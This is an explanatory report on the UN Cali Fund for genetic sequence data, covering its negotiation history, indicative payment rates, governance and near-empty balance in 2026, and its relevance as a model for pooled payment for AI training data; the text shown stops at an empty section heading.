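# The Cali Fund for genetic sequence data as a benefit-sharing model for AI

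## How the Cali Fund came about and what it asks of companies, 1992 to 2024

The Cali Fund is a United Nations conservation fund. Governments ask companies that profit from publicly available genetic sequence data to pay a small share of their profit or revenue into it. They agreed its terms in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the 1992 treaty on conserving nature, using it sustainably and fairly sharing the earnings from its genetic resources. People who want AI developers to pay for training data cite the fund because it addresses a similar problem. Commercial users draw on a vast stock of open material and nobody can work out what each item contributed, so the users pay into a common pool instead of buying each item.

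### The bargain over physical samples

The Convention on Biological Diversity's rules started with physical things such as seeds, soil microbes and vials of virus. In *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources*, governments recognised that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources and may decide who gets access to the genetic resources on their territory. A company or laboratory that wants a sample needs the country's prior informed consent. The two sides then negotiate "mutually agreed terms" on how to share the benefits if the work makes money. Countries also promised to make access easier for environmentally sound uses.

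The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary agreement of 2010, turned this outline into a procedure. Under its text, which Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office reprinted as *Nagoya Protocol* (2025), a country that requires consent must run a clear application process and issue a permit as evidence of its decision. The user and the country put their terms in writing, and these may cover intellectual property, transfers to third parties and what happens if research becomes commercial. Governments also committed to seeking the consent or involvement of indigenous and local communities that have an established right over a resource. This system is called access and benefit-sharing, and it has force because the country can withhold the sample until the user signs.

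A DNA sequence in a database gives the country no such moment. Once a laboratory has sequenced the DNA in a sample and posted the result online, anyone can download it, and a company can synthesise the DNA it needs without handling the organism. The convention defines genetic material as material containing functional units of heredity, and governments have argued for years over whether a computer file counts. Their working term for such data is "digital sequence information" (DSI), which they have never officially defined.

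In *Ebola*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Hammond (2019) reconstructed one case from patent filings, contracts and database records. In March 2014, a clinical sample from a Guinean woman with Ebola reached laboratories in Lyon and Hamburg. That July, the Bernhard Nocht Institute in Hamburg uploaded the genome of her virus to GenBank, a public database sponsored by the US government that anyone may use without conditions. When the institute sent a vial of Guinean Ebola virus to the University of Texas in February 2015, it attached a contract requiring any recipient to negotiate terms with Guinea before using the virus commercially or obtaining intellectual property from it.

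The US drug company Regeneron developed an antibody drug, REGN-EB3, without the vial, by downloading the sequence and synthesising parts of the virus. By May 2019 the US government had paid the company more than $190 million and had contracted to buy a further $215.8 million worth of doses. Hammond found no public sign of any agreement with Guinea. *Achievements and Challenges in Therapy and Vaccines Development of Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers* reports that in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mortality was roughly 33% with REGN-EB3 and one other antibody treatment, compared with about 50% with another drug, and that the US regulator authorised both antibody treatments in late 2020.

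Hammond writes as a campaigner, but the central fact is not in dispute. *Development of Clinical-Stage Human Monoclonal Antibodies That Treat Advanced Ebola Virus Disease* (Pascal, Dudgeon and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Regeneron's own scientists, gives the number of the GenBank record they used. It is less clear who was at fault. Hammond mostly blames the institute, which could have put the same conditions on the data as on the physical sample, but the briefing also credits the institute's quick work on the virus as an important part of the response to the epidemic. Guinea lost its claim because the data was published openly, which also let researchers everywhere start work at once, and any remedy for Guinea's loss risked hindering that research.

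### Why governments gave up on tracing

Governments put DSI on the convention's agenda in 2016, at the thirteenth Conference of the Parties (COP), where the treaty's member governments, its "Parties", take decisions. After six years of studies, expert groups and working groups, they had dropped one obvious remedy, which was to extend the old bargain to data by recording where each sequence came from, following it into products and paying the country of origin.

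Part of the trouble was that most entries in open repositories list no country of origin, according to *Benefit sharing*, an article on provenance data. When an entry does list a country, the depositor entered it. *Digital Sequence Information and the Access and Benefit-Sharing Obligation* describes how depositors can omit the country, get it wrong or falsify it, and how a company could lie in a patent application about which database entry it used.

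The operators of the main databases were more optimistic. In *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration*, they pointed to the field in each record for the place of collection and called their system "a realistic and viable solution for data traceability". But they also acknowledged that they do not track how anyone uses individual sequences. The records can therefore link a sequence to a country, but not to the drug or seed in which it ended up, which is the link a payment depends on.

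Even if every sequence could have been traced to its origin, it would still have been hard to price. A plant breeder may compare thousands of genomes to find one useful variant, and the comparison has value only because the other genomes are there. *Farmers’ Rights and Digital Sequence Information* puts the value in the amount of data analysed together, rarely in a single entry, and concludes that so many sources make valuation nearly impossible. *Operationalizing “One Health” as “One Digital Health” Through a Global Framework* relays a suggestion from the convention's experts that databases might make the provider country a mandatory field. This would have improved knowledge of origins, but it would not have helped divide a product's proceeds among thousands of sources.

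The alternative was to stop linking payments to sequences. An early form of this idea appeared in Article 10 of the Nagoya Protocol, in which governments agreed to consider a global mechanism for cases where a resource crosses borders or nobody can obtain consent, with the money going to conservation worldwide. Many scientists also came to favour a pooled scheme, because it could leave the databases open. *Multilateral benefit-sharing from digital sequence information will support both science and biodiversity* (Scholz, Freitag and colleagues, 2022) made their case in the year of the decisive negotiations.

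In December 2022, at COP15 in Montreal, governments adopted decision 15/9, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2022), in which they accepted that tracking and tracing all such data "is not practical". They also set criteria for any solution, including that it should bring in more than it costs, give providers and users legal clarity, avoid hindering research and remain consistent with open access to data. On that basis they established a multilateral mechanism, a collective system instead of country-by-country contracts, that included a global fund. They left nearly everything else for later, including what would trigger a payment, who would pay and how the fund would spend the money.

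The wording of the Montreal decision was weaker than that of its drafts. A Convention on Biological Diversity working group had proposed that benefits from DSI "shall be shared fairly and equitably", and had described purely bilateral deals as unlikely to pass the tests. The final version changed "shall" to "should" and dropped the statement about bilateral deals. Governments also kept the right to identify exceptions to the multilateral approach and left national access laws unchanged, and both issues came up again two years later.

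### What governments agreed in Cali

A working group met twice, in 2023 and 2024, but much was still unresolved when COP16 began in Cali. According to slides by the treaty's administrative office, the CBD Secretariat (2024), Colombia's environment minister Susana Muhamad, who was COP president, published a compromise text only on the final morning, and heads of delegation and small groups then worked it into its final form. Ramakrishnan (2024), in *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments*, reports that the plenary adopted it at about 7:30 the next morning, 2 November, after incorporating Indian amendments meant to protect countries' sovereign rights. The annex to the resulting decision 16/2, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), contains the fund's working rules.

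The mechanism covers a sequence if it is publicly available, if no contract made when the sample was taken restricts it (a contract that permits free publication does not exclude it), and if no other international benefit-sharing agreement already covers it. This leaves out a company's private sequence collection and any sequence that a country released to one user under negotiated terms. The Guinean Ebola genome, posted with no conditions, is the kind of data the mechanism is meant to cover, unless governments make separate rules for pathogens at the World Health Organization.

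Next comes the kind of business. Governments drew up an "indicative" list of seven sectors:

- pharmaceuticals
- nutraceuticals, meaning food and health supplements
- cosmetics
- animal and plant breeding
- biotechnology
- laboratory equipment for sequencing and for using sequence data
- information, scientific and technical services related to DSI, "including artificial intelligence"

AI services are thus on the list, but only if they relate to DSI. This includes a firm that sells access to a protein-design model trained on public sequences, but not one whose chatbot learned from web pages and books, unless it also uses genetic data somewhere in its business. In every listed sector, a company that makes no direct or indirect use of DSI owes nothing. Governments did not define "indirect", so a cosmetics company that buys an ingredient from a supplier who used a public sequence could argue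 either that this counts as indirect use or that it doesn't.

The request for money is also limited to entities that exceed at least two of three size thresholds, based on averages over the preceding three years: total assets of $20 million, sales of $50 million and profit of $5 million. A young biotechnology company with $100 million in the bank and no sales exceeds only the asset threshold, so the request does not apply to it. It does apply to a company with $25 million in assets and $60 million in sales, even if that company loses money.

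Public databases, public research bodies and academic institutions are not expected to pay. Database operators should, however, tell users that those who make money from the data may be expected to share that money, and should require depositors to give the country of origin where they know it. Tracing still plays a small part in dividing the money, because the geographical origin of sequences is one of the criteria for allocating funds among countries. Governments noted alongside this criterion that records of origin are often incomplete.

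### What a company would pay

A company above the thresholds should contribute 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue. Governments called these rates "indicative" and planned to settle the rates and thresholds at COP17, after a study of the effects on income and competitiveness. Decision 16/2 does not specify who chooses between profit and revenue, but *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value*, the CBD Secretariat's guide for companies, written with two UN agencies, states that the company chooses.

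A firm with revenue of $2 billion and profit of $300 million would pay $3 million at 1% of profit, or $2 million at 0.1% of revenue. It would choose the revenue basis to save $1 million.

Which basis is cheaper depends only on the profit margin. At a margin of 10%, 1% of profit equals 0.1% of revenue. The revenue basis is cheaper above that margin, and the profit basis is cheaper below it. For a firm with $2 billion in revenue, the amounts are as follows.

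| Profit | Margin | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $100 million | −5% | nothing | $2 million | nothing |
| $40 million | 2% | $0.4 million | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| $200 million | 10% | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $300 million | 15% | $3 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $600 million | 30% | $6 million | $2 million | $2 million |

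Because companies are free to choose, none has to pay more than 0.1% of its revenue, however profitable it is, and those that make a loss can pay nothing. The 0.1% limit most benefits very profitable firms, including the successful drug companies that the scheme's supporters usually have in mind.

The percentages apply to a company's whole profit or revenue, and nothing in the text limits them to products that sequence data helped to make. This follows from the choice made in Montreal, because if nobody tracks sequences into products, nobody can separate the income that depends on them from the rest. The rule is simple but only roughly fair, since a conglomerate with a small seed business would pay on everything it sells, at the same rate as a firm that relies entirely on public genomes. Governments saw this difficulty and agreed in the same decision to explore further options that take products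 and services into account.

In return, a company gets a certificate for each year in which it contributes in line with the rules. Governments will regard it as having shared its monetary benefits fairly for that year, and the certificate frees it from "any expectation to share further monetary benefits" under the mechanism for the same year. A company that makes a smaller or partial payment gets only a receipt, according to the CBD Secretariat's guide. Because the text ties certificates to monetary contributions, a loss-making firm that owes nothing would seem not to get one.

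The certificate covers only data within the mechanism, and decision 16/2 applies "without prejudice" to national access and benefit-sharing laws. Countries that have, or later pass, their own rules on sequence data are "invited" to align them so that companies do not pay twice. A country that declines can still charge a company that holds a certificate. This protects countries' sovereign rights but makes the certificate worth less to the companies whose money the fund needs.

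### Where the money goes and who decides

The money is for conservation and the sustainable use of biodiversity in developing countries and economies in transition, for research, for training and equipment to produce and use sequence data, and for indigenous peoples and local communities. Each country receives its share through a national body it chooses, such as a biodiversity fund. Governments left the formula for calculating these shares to COP17.

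At least half of the fund is meant for needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Official descriptions, such as the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), tend to state this share without qualification. But under the text governments agreed to, the half "should" go to these communities "where appropriate, and subject to national circumstances and national legislation", and it may go through government authorities or directly to institutions that the communities name. A government on poor terms with its indigenous population could use this wording to keep the money.

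The Conference of the Parties has final authority over the fund. A 24-member steering committee under it decides by consensus. Fifteen members come from governments, seven from indigenous peoples and local communities, and two from UN bodies. Civil society, scientific institutions and the private sector have two observers each, so the companies that are supposed to supply the money can speak but not vote. The UN's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office holds and administers the contributions. The UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme are partners in the fund, and the CBD Secretariat hosts its staff. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 with staff on partial loan from the Secretariat because there was no money for a secretariat of its own.

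### What "should" means

Nearly every sentence about payment in decision 16/2 uses the word "should", which in treaty drafting expresses a recommendation, rather than "shall", which creates an obligation. Under the Nagoya Protocol, benefits from genetic resources "shall be shared" with the providing country, but in the Cali text, users "should" share benefits and large companies "should" contribute. A company that ignores the request breaks no rule of the fund, which cannot invoice companies, audit their accounts or penalize them. The Pacific delegations' *Summary report CBD COP 16 (2024)* states that contributions are voluntary.

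The larger difference between the Nagoya Protocol and decision 16/2 is in what governments agreed to do. Treaties of this kind bind states, and even the protocol's "shall" reaches a company only through national law. Under the protocol, each member "shall take legislative, administrative or policy measures" to see that users share benefits. Under paragraph 13 of decision 16/2, governments are only "invited" to take such measures "to incentivize" companies to contribute. A country could respond with a law that makes the 1% compulsory for firms in its jurisdiction, with a tax credit or a procurement preference for certificate holders, or with nothing. The CBD Secretariat's *Guide for Parties*, which notes that it is not an official interpretation, suggests only that governments "consider incentives".

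The invitation extends to countries outside the convention, including the United States, which has never ratified it but is home to Regeneron and much of the biotechnology industry. A US company would have a legal duty at home to pay only if the US government created one.

The soft wording still has some uses. Companies that want to pay have a definite figure, campaigners have a standard to hold other companies to, and legislatures can copy the thresholds and rates into law without reopening the negotiation. Each of these uses depends on a board, a campaign or a parliament acting. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the fund was still nearly empty at the end of October 2026, two years after the Cali meeting.

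## What the fund collected and what governments changed, 2025 to 2026

The Cali Fund opened on 25 February 2025 in Rome, at the resumed session of COP16. A preparatory document had raised the possibility of collecting $1 billion a year from the sectors concerned. By 20 October 2026, as COP17 was starting in Yerevan, Armenia, the fund had received $7,085, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

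### The first payments

Before the launch, a UK government department looking for donors invited at least two companies to take part in the fund, but none accepted, according to Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. At the launch, a spokesperson for the convention said the first contributions might come that spring. Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, was the first to pledge money but did not pay, and the fund was still empty in August, according to Carbon Brief's *Revealed Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation*.

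The fund received its first $1,000 on 19 November 2025, during the COP30 climate summit. The money came from TierraViva AI, a British start-up founded in 2023 that uses AI to support conservation and has a team of programmers in Nairobi. Its chief executive, Paul Oldham, is an anthropologist whose research had helped governments decide which sectors to list. He called the payment an "ice-breaker" for companies that were hesitating. TierraViva AI did not owe a payment because it is too small to meet the fund's size thresholds.

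Two more companies had paid by October 2026. Prozomix, also British, gave $5,000, and E-BIOM, from Belgium, gave $1,085. Two others had pledged a further $3,571, bringing total payments and pledges to $10,656.

The fund had collected $7,085, which is what companies with combined sales of about $7 million would pay at the indicative rate of 0.1% of revenue. A single company at two of the size thresholds, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit, would pay $50,000 whether the payment was based on revenue or profit, about seven times the fund's total.

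Governments have meanwhile paid to get the fund running. In a draft decision for COP17, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, they thanked Germany, Norway, Britain and the European Union for their support. According to the Cali Fund's annual report, the borrowed staff chose the 24-member steering committee from 95 nominations in 2025 and organised two meetings, one online and one in Bonn, at which the committee agreed its procedures and conflict-of-interest rules. Flying the committee to Bonn almost certainly cost more than companies have given the fund so far.

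### Why companies have held back

*How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026), written for the investigative outlet DeSmog, analysed consultation responses in which trade bodies set out their objections. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), which represents the drug industry at the UN, called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. It called the indicative rates "premature" and "commercially unrealistic", and proposed that companies decide how much to give. The UK Bioindustry Association, which has about 600 members, called official hopes for the fund's income "unrealistically high" and asked for "clear incentives".

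Some complaints concern missing definitions. Governments have not defined DSI or "direct and indirect use" of it, so a company may be unable to tell whether the request applies to it. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors genetically modified organisms and seeds, is sceptical when companies cite unclear rules as a reason for staying away from the fund. But governments partly conceded in Yerevan that the rules are unclear, where the draft decision invited everyone concerned to submit views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

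The rates also apply to a company's whole profit or revenue, however little of it depends on sequence data. Guilherme Cintra, the IFPMA's director of innovation policy, told AFP that the mechanism "relies on inaccurate assumptions about how data is used in the discovery of medicines". A drug company that consulted public sequences early in a project and then spent years on chemistry and clinical trials would pay at the same rate as a company that sells proteins copied directly from a database. The objection is reasonable, but a narrower charge would bring back the tracing problem that led governments to choose a pooled payment.

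Companies also fear paying twice. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) reports that Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their access laws to cover sequence data from their territory, although enforcement at the public databases is limited. The fund's certificate does not override such laws, so the IFPMA wanted a guarantee that a contribution would replace any payment for sequence data due under national or international law. This is probably the companies' strongest objection, because a voluntary payment that settles no legal claim is hard to justify. The steering committee cannot solve the problem alone, since only the countries concerned can change their laws.

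Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told AFP that as long as incentives are weak and differ between countries, companies will ask why they should contribute when their rivals don't. Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had passed or was discussing legislation to encourage contributions.

The United States makes this worse because its government is outside the treaty and there is little prospect of a US law requiring American companies to contribute. They can do so voluntarily, as Ginkgo has pledged to, but a Swiss or Japanese drug company that gave up 0.1% of its revenue would be competing with American companies that contributed nothing. Member countries could try to charge American companies on sales in their markets, but so far they have not imposed such a charge even on their own firms.

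Some companies have asked where their money would go. Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India described safeguards on spending as the main hurdle that companies raise, and Oldham expected them to ask what they would get in return. A researcher involved in the negotiations told Carbon Brief that companies' hesitation to pay could also be "driven by industry bodies" that do not want early payments to set a precedent for later ones.

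The industry's demands are hard to satisfy together. A law that charged every company in a sector would largely deal with the problem of rivals who pay nothing, at least within one country. But the IFPMA wants a guarantee that the fund will stay voluntary, and has complained that parts of decision 16/2 "do not go far enough in creating a truly voluntary mechanism". If governments gave that guarantee, they could persuade companies only through tax breaks, procurement rules and reputation.

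When the first payment, of $1,000, arrived, the convention's spokesperson defended the fund, telling reporters that governments had set it up in "very short order", that "many discussions" with possible donors were under way and that the payment showed the system worked. June Rubis, who represents Asian indigenous peoples and local communities on the steering committee, asked companies to see contributions "not as philanthropy, but as participation in a globally endorsed system". Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argued that complaints about legal uncertainty would be more believable if trade bodies encouraged their large members to start paying. An Lambrechts of Greenpeace International concluded that "voluntary contributions are simply not delivering". Landry thought the small sum alone did not show that the mechanism had failed, because governments had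 yet to create the conditions in which companies would pay.

### What the fund could raise

Makowska-Curran's June 2026 working paper from the LSE's Grantham Research Institute gives the first global estimate of the fund's income based on individual companies' accounts. It uses company data from Orbis, Moody's commercial database. Makowska-Curran applied the size thresholds to companies in the seven listed sectors and found 21,690 eligible ones in 100 member countries, then assumed that each would choose the cheaper of the two payment bases.

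If all of them paid, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year, an average of about $166,000 per company. The 100 largest contributors would supply 27.6% of this, or nearly $1 billion.

Makowska-Curran also estimated income under what the paper calls realistic voluntary uptake. Participation rates in the model differ by sector because earlier research on voluntary schemes found that large, visible companies with consumer brands are more likely to join than companies that sell to other businesses. Income falls to $929 million a year, and the drug industry's share almost doubles. The dollar amounts for the two sectors below are calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

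| | Every eligible company pays | Realistic voluntary uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Total per year | $3.6 billion | $929 million |
| Pharmaceuticals | 26.3%, about $950 million | 49.6%, about $460 million |
| Information services and AI | 25.2%, about $910 million | 11.1%, about $100 million |

In the voluntary case, the drug industry pays about half of what it would under full participation, and information and AI companies pay about a ninth. So the fund would depend most on the drug industry, whose trade body has attacked the fund's terms, and would get little from AI-related companies unless governments made them pay.

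For Norway, Makowska-Curran's estimate of what companies would owe under full participation, $24.7 million a year, is close to the $24.8 million in a separate study by the consultancy Menon Economics. The British figures are harder to compare because Makowska-Curran's, about $98 million, allows for companies that would not pay, while an earlier study's, $57 million to $79 million, assumes that every company pays and covers fewer sectors. The assumption about how many companies would pay has much weaker support. Three companies have paid, and the $929 million forecast is about 130,000 times what they gave. Makowska-Curran points out that voluntary schemes tend to start slowly and that the forecast will overstate the early years, but there is no evidence so far that the fund is on the way to that sum.

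Income would also vary from year to year, because a company that makes a loss owes nothing. Between the period used to test eligibility and 2023, 17% of eligible companies switched between paying on profit, paying on revenue and paying nothing. Most large drug companies are profitable enough to pay on revenue even in bad years, so they are a steadier source of income as well as a larger one.

These totals exclude American companies because the study covers only treaty members. Even full participation would cover only a small part of the shortfall in conservation funding. Makowska-Curran cites an estimate that the shortfall is about $700 billion a year worldwide, and $3.6 billion is about 0.5% of that.

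### How the choice of formula moves the money

Decision 16/2 gave three criteria for dividing the money among countries: their biodiversity, the geographical origin of the sequence data, and their need for money and training. Governments did not decide how much weight each criterion should have. Makowska-Curran calculated the allocation under different weights and found that origin mattered most.

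Giving more weight to where the data came from would shift money toward wealthy countries with large research sectors, which account for much of the publicly deposited data, even though this criterion seems closest to the fund's purpose. When origin was the only criterion, 47.8% of the money went to the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes most developed economies, and 6.4% went to African states. Canada, which gains slightly when the criteria have equal weight, became the largest net recipient in the study. This is an extreme case, since decision 16/2 lists two other criteria and directs much of the money to developing countries.

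With equal weights and a formula that adds the scores together, African states would receive $140 million after subtracting what their own companies would pay, and Latin America and the Caribbean would receive a net $90 million. The Western group would pay a net $322 million, and the Asia-Pacific group, which includes China and Japan, would pay a net $367 million. Thirty-three countries switched between net payer and net recipient depending on the weights.

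Changing the type of formula can shift money between countries even if the weights stay the same, and it can matter as much as the weights, which governments argue about openly. Suppose two countries are competing for $100 million on two equally weighted scores. Country A scores 0.9 for biodiversity and 0.1 for need, and country B scores 0.5 for both. If the formula averages the scores, each country gets 0.5 and they split the money equally. If it multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.5, so A receives $37.5 million and B $62.5 million. Multiplying reduces the share of a country that scores low on any one criterion. Makowska-Curran found that the type of formula and the method of putting different measures on a common scale could together move up to 13.3 percentage points of the money away from Western countries.

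### What governments decided in Yerevan

COP17 ended on 31 October 2026 after a final plenary of nearly 12 hours. Public money for nature was shrinking, and rich countries had missed their target of at least $20 billion a year by 2025, which made the fund's failure to bring in private money more awkward. Carbon Brief reports that governments approved all the major negotiating texts. The terms for the fund were in the draft decision by the COP president, Hambardzum Matevosyan. Governments sometimes amend such drafts in the final hours, as they did in Cali, so some details of the adopted decision may differ.

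In the draft, governments reaffirm the existing rates. The study meant to help them settle the rates and thresholds was ready, but they passed it to one of the convention's subsidiary bodies for further consideration. They adopted neither the free choice of contribution that the IFPMA had asked for nor the compulsory charge that campaigners wanted.

Governments did promise companies that they would reconsider the basis of payment. They asked the secretariat to commission a study of "proportionate contribution pathways", including one based on products and services. Under that option, a conglomerate might pay only on the seeds or medicines that rely on sequence data. This would be fairer to companies that use little data, but someone would have to decide which products count. If the rate stayed the same, each paying company would also contribute less. Third World Network reported after Cali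 that governments had scheduled additional payment options for adoption at COP17. The draft moves them to COP18, which Quito will host in 2028.

A new working group, open to all member governments, will prepare recommendations for that meeting if the group gets funding. It will consider the products-and-services study and its links with the certificates.

Governments also backed the steering committee in issuing annual certificates on a transitional basis, to attract contributors and to learn from experience before a review at COP18. The benefit of holding a certificate is still unclear, because the committee has yet to settle its wording, legal effect and scope, and governments are still collecting views on what each country would have to do to recognise it. A country such as India or Brazil might therefore not accept an early contributor's certificate as a reason to waive its own charge.

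The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the mechanism "must not become another route for extracting, digitising and commercialising genetic resources" without consent and accountability. It wanted provider countries and communities to have a say in how others generate and use the data. Even a generous pooled payment would not give them that say, because companies pay after the data is already public.

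### The $150 million threshold

Governments also put off deciding on a permanent formula for dividing the money until COP18. Until then, the draft authorises the steering committee to use an interim formula, but only if the fund reaches $150 million. This formula allocates half the money for developing countries and economies in transition, and half for indigenous peoples and local communities. At exactly $150 million, the amounts would be as follows.

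| Recipients and basis | Share of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries, in equal parts | 10% | $15 million |
| Eligible countries, with more for those with lower income per person | 5% | $7.5 million |
| Eligible countries, by a biodiversity index | 35% | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | 45% | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | 5% | $7.5 million |

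The biodiversity index comes from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that already uses it to divide money for nature among developing countries. The communities' share in developing countries and economies in transition is divided among countries in the same way. The interim formula does not depend on where sequence data came from, which avoids the result Makowska-Curran warned about. It also means that a country like Guinea would receive no extra money when a company used a sequence from its territory.

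The threshold is about 21,000 times what the fund had collected by October 2026. To reach it by COP18, the fund would need roughly $75 million a year, about 8% of Makowska-Curran's voluntary forecast. The 100 largest potential contributors would owe an average of nearly $10 million each a year, so about 15 of them could close the gap with one full annual payment each. If they don't, the committee will have to hold whatever the fund has collected until governments adopt a permanent formula, and the interim formula expires when the Quito meeting ends.

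## The Cali Fund in the debate over AI training data, 2025 to 2026

With the Cali Fund nearly empty, people who cite it in arguments about AI rely on the principle behind it. The case for applying that principle to AI training data rests on four claims:

- The material comes from a very large number of contributors.
- It is openly available, so a company can copy it without asking.
- Nobody can follow a single item through training and into a product.
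- The companies that profit are mostly far away from the people who supplied the material.

If all four are true, paying for each item is impractical and paying nothing seems unfair, which leaves a payment into a common pool.

### Models trained on genetic sequences

In generative biology, developers train AI models on biological sequences and use them to design new proteins, DNA or organisms. The models learn patterns in the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins, much as a chatbot learns which words tend to follow others. A user can then ask for a new sequence, and a laboratory can build the molecule. The Cali Fund is directly relevant to this field, not just an analogy, because much of the training data is the public sequence data that governments created the fund to cover.

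The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and the chip maker Nvidia trained the model Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 100,000 species. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on public protein sequences. AlphaFold's lead scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Jim Thomas, a researcher who writes for campaign groups, has made the fullest argument that AI models trained on genetic sequences weaken benefit-sharing. In *AI's Large Looting Models?*, a study for the technology watchdog ETC Group, Thomas (2025) argues that scientists collected many of the sequences before generative AI existed, so the people who provided those samples cannot have agreed to this use. He adds that digitisation separates a sequence from the place it came from, and that training makes it "irretrievable and untraceable", so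 a community can neither withdraw its data nor show that a product depends on it.

In the Ebola case, Regeneron's scientists could give the number of the GenBank record they had used to make their drug. A company that uses Evo 2 to design a new protein cannot identify a single source record, because the output draws on patterns from the whole training set. Generative biology therefore strengthens the practical case for a pooled payment and also removes the evidence that a country like Guinea would need to claim anything more.

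Thomas also warns that products developed with AI may compete with the people whose plants supplied the data. The company Arzeda used AI to design an enzyme that turns one sweet compound from stevia, Reb A, into a better-tasting one, Reb M. Splenda sells the resulting sweetener, which competes with the stevia that farmers grow. The Guaraní people of Paraguay first cultivated the plant. Reb A is normally extracted from stevia, so growers may lose less than this example suggests. But Thomas adds that flavour companies can use even the prospect of a substitute to push down the prices they pay growers, and a payment to a global conservation fund would not replace a farmer's lost income.

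### Whether the developers are asked to pay

*New Global Biodiversity Fund Seeks $1 Billion* (2024), a note by the law firm Covington, calls the fund's choice of sectors "arbitrary". Because the list includes AI, Thomas suggests in *Large Looting Models* (Bot Populi, June 2026) that this may be the first UN decision to recognise that AI companies "should pay providers for training data".

That goes further than the decision does. Governments have accepted only that large companies selling AI services related to genetic data should contribute to a conservation fund, not that they should pay the data's providers.

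Even for generative biology, the request misses some important developers. The Arc Institute gives Evo 2 away and, as a non-profit, is unlikely to exceed two of the three size thresholds, whatever its assets. Nvidia is easily large enough, but it is American, and the US is not a party to the treaty. A drug company that designs a protein with Evo 2 may never open a sequence database, so whether the request applies to it depends on what "indirect use" turns out to mean. DSI is also undefined, so it is open to dispute whether the protein sequences AlphaFold relies on count.

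Bot Populi roughly estimates that six large AI companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Alibaba, would together have been asked for between $1.5 billion and $3.74 billion based on their 2024 results. The range presumably reflects the two ways of calculating payments. If so, the total could be no higher than the lower figure, since each company may choose the cheaper option. Even that figure counts all of Amazon's retail sales, and four of the five named companies are American.

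### How well the analogy fits text and images

Most of the dispute over training data concerns books, journalism, pictures, music and posts. This material also comes from very many people, but they are spread unevenly across countries. Victor Pavarin of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, has pointed out that developers train the dominant models mainly on data from the Global North. A pool that paid by volume would therefore send most of its money to rich countries. Makowska-Curran found a similar result when dividing the Cali Fund by the origin of sequences alone. Governments could correct for this in the Cali Fund by giving weight to biodiversity and need. A fund for culture would need a different measure, and it is hard to think of one as widely accepted as a count of species.

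The claim about open availability is weaker for text. The Biologist's *Feeding the machine* describes how industry turned to open sequence databases as rules on collecting physical samples tightened. A newspaper article may be as easy to download as a sequence, but someone usually owns the copyright. The owner may be able to sue or sell a licence, though countries differ on whether training requires permission. Reddit, the discussion site, had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million by early 2024 and passed none of the money to the volunteers who wrote the posts. A company that controls access to a large collection can sell that access without a pooled fund, but the contributors may not benefit.

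Ownership is also the biggest difference between the two kinds of data. States have sovereign rights over genetic resources, so governments could negotiate one collective arrangement for everything their territories had contributed. No government has a comparable claim to its citizens' novels. To put copyrighted books into a compulsory pool, a legislature would have to limit authors' right to refuse, as a government committee in India has proposed. A pool could instead leave copyright alone and charge for using material that nobody owns or that its authors have released for free use, such as old books and Wikipedia.

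The analogy fits best where copyright protects contributors poorly. A community's songs, designs and oral knowledge are often too old for copyright or have no single author, just as generations of farmers may have developed a crop variety. The lack of copyright does not make this material free for anyone to take. KM Gopakumar of Third World Network has noted that indigenous communities do not regard their knowledge as public domain, because they hold it collectively and it continues to develop.

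### Why nobody can price a single training example

The claim about tracing holds for text at least as well as for DNA. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so a given parameter ends up reflecting a great many examples. The direct way to find out what one article contributed is to retrain the model without it and compare the results, which would take a full training run for every article. Researchers can approximate an example's influence with less computation.

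Even a perfect measurement of each work's contribution would be a poor basis for payment. If a model learned about an event from 1,000 similar articles, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would seem to be worth almost nothing, even though the model could not have learned about the event without any of them. The separate contributions do not add up to the value of the collection. The same is true when a plant breeder compares thousands of genomes.

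However, a model sometimes reproduces a passage nearly word for word, and an AI search service can record which articles it fetches to answer a question. In those cases, a developer could pay a particular publisher. Pooled payment is for the rest of the training data, where no such record exists.

American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, which is a reason to send money to contributors in other countries. But the case for compensating contributors does not depend on distance, since a journalist in New York may also have a claim against a company in San Francisco. At a June 2025 session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the South African technology lawyer Deshni Govender argued that "extractive practices often happen within countries", sometimes in the name of open collaboration. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025)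 records the discussion, which was about data for African languages.

### What happens to consent

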